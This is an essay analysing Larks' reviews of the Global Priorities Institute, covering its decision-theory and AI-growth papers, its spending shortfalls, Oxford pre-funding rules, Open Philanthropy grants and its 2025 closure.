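P(A ≥ x) ≥ P(B ≥ x) for every x, with P(A ≥ x) > P(B ≥ x) for some x

This is hard to reject, but it seems to settle very little. For example, a 50% chance of gaining 3 has a higher expected value than a certain gain of 1, but it gives a lower chance of gaining at least 1, so neither option dominates.

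The comparison changes if you care about the total value of the world and are very unsure about it. Suppose everything outside your control has a value centred on 0 that could easily be 10 or 20 in either direction. The table uses a Laplace distribution with scale 10, which has a peak in the middle and exponential tails. The last column adds a long shot with an expected value of 2, higher than either of the others.

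| The world is worth at least | Certain gain of 1 | 50% chance of 3 | One-in-a-million chance of 2 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | 93.9% | 94.1% | 93.2% |
| 0 | 54.8% | 56.5% | 50.0% |
| 20 | 7.5% | 8.0% | 6.8% |
| 1,000,000 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0.0001% |

The 50% gamble now beats the certain gain at every level, including those not shown, so you must prefer it. The long shot beats the certain gain only at enormous values and does worse at ordinary ones, so you may turn it down. For the long shot to dominate, the background uncertainty would have to be more than a hundred thousand times as wide. If the uncertainty followed a normal bell curve, the 50% gamble would never dominate, however wide the curve was, because the certain gain would always do better at sufficiently low levels.

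Larks called the principle attractive in itself and said it kept nearly all the benefits of maximising expected value without the Pascalian problems. He did not mention what it could mean for his readers. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, a $100 gift to AI safety has about a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing a catastrophe. Tarsney names reducing existential risk as an area where people face this kind of choice, so a donor who accepts his theory might be free to buy malaria nets instead. But *Layman’s Summary of Resolving Pascallian Decision Problems with Stochastic Dominance* emphasises that the gamble can be better by the theory's own standard if our uncertainty about the value of the whole universe is extremely wide, as it may be. Donors cannot tell from the theory alone which case applies to them.

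In *Infinite Ethics 101*, Sempere (2022) called it absurd to replace expected value entirely, since this leaves many pairs of options unranked. He suggested using dominance as a backup when expected values fail. That seems reasonable for infinite or undefined values, but it would not help with Pascal's mugging, where the expected values are finite and the problem is that people dislike the answer.

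### Cluelessness and our place in history

David Thorstad and Andreas Mogensen considered cluelessness, the problem that the long-run effects of our actions matter so much, and are so hard to predict, that we may have no idea which action is best. In *Heuristics for clueless agents* (2020), they suggested that simple local rules might justify ignoring those effects in ordinary decisions. In *Tough enough?* (2020), they defended robust satisficing, which means choosing a policy that does well enough across many possible futures rather than the one with the highest expected value. Larks summarised both papers without assessing either, although a donor who accepted robust satisficing might choose a different charity.

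He did the same with two papers about what we can infer from our own existence. According to the Doomsday argument, you can be treated as a random member of all the humans who will ever live, so your early position suggests that there will probably not be vastly more people after you. A common reply is that your existence is evidence for a larger total population, which cancels this inference. Mogensen argued in *Doomsday rings twice* (2019) that our time also seems unusually influential, which supports a second inference that the usual reply cannot cancel. In *Simulation Expectation* (2021), Teruji Thomas refined Nick Bostrom's argument that we may be living in a computer simulation by asking how many simulated people are like us, not just how many there are.

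### Growth under transformative AI

*Economic growth under transformative AI* (2020), by Trammell and Anton Korinek, has the clearest connection to AI of these papers. It surveys what different economic models predict if AI becomes very capable. Larks singled out two questions on which the models differ: whether AI can fully replace human labour, and whether AI systems can make more AI systems.

A simple example shows why the first question matters. When production needs both workers and machines, adding machines to a fixed workforce brings smaller and smaller gains. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one can replace the other. Take an economy that produces 1 unit with one unit of labour and one of machinery, and increase the machinery to 100 units. If the elasticity is 0.5, output rises to 1.98 and can never reach 2, because the work that only humans can do limits output.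 If the elasticity is 2, output rises to about 30 and can keep growing as long as people build more machines.

If machines can do everything that workers do, output becomes proportional to the number of machines. Suppose £100 of machines produces £20 a year, their owners reinvest half of that, and 5% of the machines wear out each year. The economy then grows by 5% a year without any new inventions. If better technology doubles what each machine produces, growth rises to 15%. Steady technical progress produces steady growth in an economy that depends on workers, but in this economy it would make growth accelerate.

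AI could also speed up technical progress itself. Today the number of human researchers limits the rate of new ideas, but if AI does the research, better technology allows more of it. Suppose each doubling of technology also doubles research effort. If each doubling takes twice as much work as the last, doublings arrive at a constant rate. If it takes four times as much work, because good ideas are running out, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. If it takes the same amount of work, each doubling takes half as long, so 20 years is followed by 10, then 5, with infinitely many doublings within 40 years. Energy or materials would run short before that happened, but growth could become extremely fast first.

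Larks particularly liked how these abrupt changes followed from the analysis, and thought the paper united AI and economics well. I agree with him about the abruptness, since an elasticity slightly below 1 and one slightly above it would look almost the same in today's data but lead to completely different long-run futures. This is also why his label for the paper, "forecasting", seems generous. The models show what would follow from each assumption, but a forecaster would still have to find out how well AI replaces human work and how quickly ideas are getting harder to find. Trammell and Korinek published a later version of the survey through the National Bureau of Economic Research in 2023.

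## GPI's finances and Larks' donation decisions

GPI spent a total of £2.45 million in the three academic years for which Larks reported its spending. He had also reported planned spending for two of those years, and in both GPI spent much less than planned.

| Academic year | Planned | Spent | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018/19 | no figure | £600,000 | |
| 2019/20 | £1.4 million | £850,000 | £550,000 (39%) |
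| 2020/21 | £1.4 million | £1.0 million | £400,000 (29%) |
| 2021/22 | £1.8 million | no figure | |

The pandemic may explain some of the first shortfall, since Larks noted in 2020 that many organisations had spent less than they expected during it. But it reached Britain about halfway through the academic year, when GPI would already have spent about £700,000 if it had been on course to spend £1.4 million. GPI spent only £850,000 in the whole year, and it would still have paid salaries during lockdown, so it was probably behind on hiring before the pandemic began. If GPI had spent the same share of its plan in 2021/22 as in the two previous years, it would have spent between £1.1 million and £1.3 million.

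Larks' 2018 review puts GPI's budget for 2019 at around $1.5 million, a little under £1.2 million. This seems to cover a calendar year, so it isn't the missing plan for 2018/19. It still looks optimistic, because GPI spent well under £1.2 million in each of the two academic years that overlapped with 2019.

Larks never calculated a cost per paper, but his figures allow a rough estimate. He discussed five works in 2019, when GPI spent £600,000, and seven in 2020, when it spent £850,000, which is about £120,000 per work in each year. At the planned spending of £1.4 million, the 2020 works would have cost £200,000 each, so a donor who relied on GPI's plans would have thought it much more expensive than it was. The same calculation for 2021 gives £250,000 per work, but this means little because Larks left out some of that year's papers.

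### Contracts paid for in advance

Larks reported in 2018 that Oxford's rules required GPI to pre-fund researchers, meaning it needed the money for a researcher's entire contract of four to five years before hiring anyone. For example, if a post cost £70,000 a year for four years, GPI would need £280,000 before hiring, while a charity that hires on one year's money would need £70,000. A £10,000 gift would be a seventh of what the charity needs but a twenty-eighth of what GPI needs, and it would add no research at GPI until someone supplied the other £270,000.

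Four years' work costs £280,000 either way, but donors who pre-fund it pay sooner. If they could earn 5% a year on the money in the meantime, paying £70,000 at the start of each year would cost the equivalent of £261,000 today, so pre-funding costs about 7% more.

Losing the chance to stop funding a post could cost donors more. If one researcher in four did so badly that donors would end their support after a year, they would spend an average of £227,500 per post with yearly funding, compared with £280,000 with pre-funding. The difference would pay for work they did not want. But a researcher with four years of secure funding can take on a slow and difficult problem. Larks put more weight on the need to keep convincing donors. He argued that large reserves increase the risk of an organisation "going rogue", and that future donations should pay for future work.

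Pre-funding also explains why runway, Larks' measure of reserves in years of spending, meant little for GPI. An institute that has just hired four researchers on the terms above might hold £1.12 million and spend £280,000 a year, which gives it four years of runway. But the researchers' contracts account for all of the money, so the institute cannot hire a fifth researcher or extend anyone's contract. Two years later it would have two years of runway and still nothing to spare. A donor would learn more from the dates on which its contracts and grants end. Larks reported such dates for the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, which was in a similar position. In 2019 its existing grants were due to run out by mid-2024.

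A small donor could still have helped GPI by paying the rest of the cost of a post, or by funding something cheaper, such as a seminar or a visiting researcher. The donor would first have had to ask GPI what still needed funding. In 2018 GPI gave Larks examples of the people it would like to hire with more money, but he didn't publish a list of posts or the amounts still needed.

### Half of each researcher's time

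GPI's policy of letting staff spend half their time on outside projects could raise the cost of its research much more than pre-funding does. If the outside work is worth nothing to the donor, the £70,000 post above buys only half a year of useful research, equivalent to £140,000 for a full year. If the outside work is half as valuable as the rest, a full year's worth costs about £93,000, and if it is equally valuable, the cost stays at £70,000. Larks' only evidence for the last case was one paper, Trammell's on moral uncertainty. GPI told him that the policy was meant to attract talented people, so the alternative might have been a less able researcher who worked full time.

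In the same entry, Larks wrote that the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the effective altruism community, was setting up the Forethought Foundation for Global Priorities Research. He thought Forethought seemed very similar to GPI, except that it was not part of Oxford. A donor who liked GPI's subject but disliked the university's hiring rules could therefore consider Forethought instead, though it could not offer its researchers an Oxford post. Larks did not otherwise compare the two.

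By the 2020 review, four postdoctoral researchers had joined GPI: Benjamin Tereick and Loren Fryxell in economics, and David Thorstad and Jacob Barrett in philosophy. In early 2021, a freeze stopped the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an older research group in the same department and offices, from hiring, but GPI kept recruiting long afterwards.

### Open Philanthropy's grants

Few donors can supply £280,000 at once, but Open Philanthropy could. It lists six awards to GPI, worth $17.6 million in total.

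| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| February 2018 | $3,112,969 | General support over five years |
| April 2020 | $3,298,715 | General support, mainly for new researchers |
| June 2021 | $3,333,997 | General support over four years |
| August 2022 | $2,296,001 | General support over two years |
| February 2023 | $2,506,291 | Operational costs |
| October 2023 | $3,078,461 | Operational costs |

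According to Open Philanthropy's *Global Priorities Institute* grant page, GPI intended to use the first award to hire three research fellows and two operations staff, move to a larger office, and host visitors and seminars. The award includes a supplement from August 2019. A committee set the size of the second award by combining its members' judgements, and Open Philanthropy expected GPI to hire more early-career fellows.

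By June 2021 Open Philanthropy had awarded GPI about $9.7 million, roughly three times what GPI had spent in the three years in Larks' table. Much of this pre-funded later years, so it doesn't show that GPI had money to spare. But together with the shortfalls, it suggests that hiring limited GPI's growth more than money did, in which case a small gift would have changed little.

Larks disliked Open Philanthropy's practice of sometimes covering only 50% or 60% of a charity's needs. A 50% cap would give small donors more influence, because each pound they gave would allow Open Philanthropy to give another. Open Philanthropy's account of its 2018 grant to GPI doesn't mention such a cap.

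Open Philanthropy's support is weaker evidence of GPI's value for AI safety than the total suggests. Open Philanthropy has a separate programme on risks from advanced AI, but it filed the first three grants under "Other Areas". It described the 2021 grant as part of its effort to increase the number of people researching humanity's long-run future. From August 2022, it placed its support for GPI under global catastrophic risks, a heading that includes pandemics as well as AI.

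Open Philanthropy was not entirely separate from GPI. Nick Beckstead, who investigated its 2018 and 2021 grants to GPI, also wrote a paper on tiny probabilities with GPI's Teruji Thomas. In 2021 Larks passed on a more general worry that nearly everyone able to evaluate Open Philanthropy had received its money or might want to.

### Where Larks gave his own money

Larks published his donation decisions in rot13, a simple letter-substitution code, so that readers could reach their own conclusions first. He discussed GPI in the 2018 decision, together with FHI. He said that GPI had promising papers in progress and that both institutions had highly qualified researchers who shared his values. But he thought that pre-funding "significantly increases the effective cost of funding research there", though he conceded that hiring in the San Francisco Bay Area was not cheap either.

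Larks chose the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a technical research group at Berkeley, and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a very small organisation with staff in several places. His concession matters for the choice of CHAI. If a researcher in Berkeley costs 10% more than one in Oxford, that outweighs the 7% that pre-funding adds by making donors pay early, though not the disadvantage of being unable to stop funding. Larks did not make this comparison. The quality and volume of CHAI's work, which had impressed him, gave him better reasons to prefer it.

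Reserves seem to have had little effect on Larks' decisions. In 2018 he thought one year's reserves gave a charity plenty of time to raise more money, yet CHAI had about two. He passed over Ought, a San Francisco research group with about half a year's reserves, because he thought it needed money slightly less than some others did. GPI's lack of a meaningful runway figure therefore probably did it little harm.

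For a small donor, the most important difference between the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and GPI was that even a modest gift to the former could buy extra hours from its existing part-time researchers. The institute wanted $1.5 million to cover three years, about the same as GPI's budget for 2019 alone, and planned to use it to make those researchers full time. Larks also planned to reward individual researchers after they had done useful work, because he thought paying in advance for uncertain results was a poor system. Pre-funding extends that system by requiring donors to pay for four or five years of uncertain results.

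Larks did not mention GPI in his 2019 or 2020 donation decisions. In 2020 he wrote that more and more of the best work was happening in places unlikely to benefit from more money, such as FHI, DeepMind and OpenAI. He intended to make a significant donation to CHAI and expected to support the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which helps university groups with things that are hard to arrange inside a university, such as hiring engineers and assistants. He also said he would give again to the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to individuals and small projects.

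The Berkeley initiative partly addressed his complaint about universities, since it could support academic research without going through the university's own hiring. But Larks did not list GPI among the initiative's partners in 2021, so a donor could not have used it to help GPI.

In 2021 Larks gave to the Long-Term Future Fund and said the Berkeley initiative would probably have been his second choice. He stressed that readers should not treat this as a recommendation because he had conflicts of interest. Many of the organisations he thought did the best research were companies or were already well funded, and others disclosed too little for him to evaluate them. He did not say whether GPI was in any of these groups.

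Larks applied his disclosure standard unevenly. He criticised the fund's website for omitting 55 grants worth about $3.5 million, but still gave to the fund because it had privately shown him enough information. Most of his readers could not see that information, though they could all read the budget figures GPI gave him.

### After the reviews

According to *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*, Eva Vivalt succeeded Hilary Greaves as director, taking leave from the University of Toronto for the post. GPI came to rely more on researchers elsewhere, whom it supported more with ideas and events than with money. It kept only small groups of its own in economics and psychology, and expected to have most of its influence through the outside researchers. Larks' reviews would have missed much of that influence.

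GPI closed at the end of July 2025. On its closing page, it gave no reason and did not say where its staff would go. It expected interested researchers to continue many strands of its work and offered a mailing list for news of any future research with the same mission. Open Philanthropy made its last listed award to GPI 21 months before the closure. This does not show that GPI ran out of money, since Open Philanthropy's grants often covered several years and other donors may have contributed.

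By then GPI had held 20 academic workshops. Participants in its programme for economists preparing for doctoral study had taken up 14 places at universities including Stanford, MIT and the London School of Economics.

GPI's work had also moved closer to AI safety. Its final list of philosophy publications has a section on risks from AI with thirteen entries, all dated 2023 or later. Four of them, with Thornley as first or only author, are about designing AI systems that people can reliably shut down. Thorstad wrote two others, *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* and *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show*.
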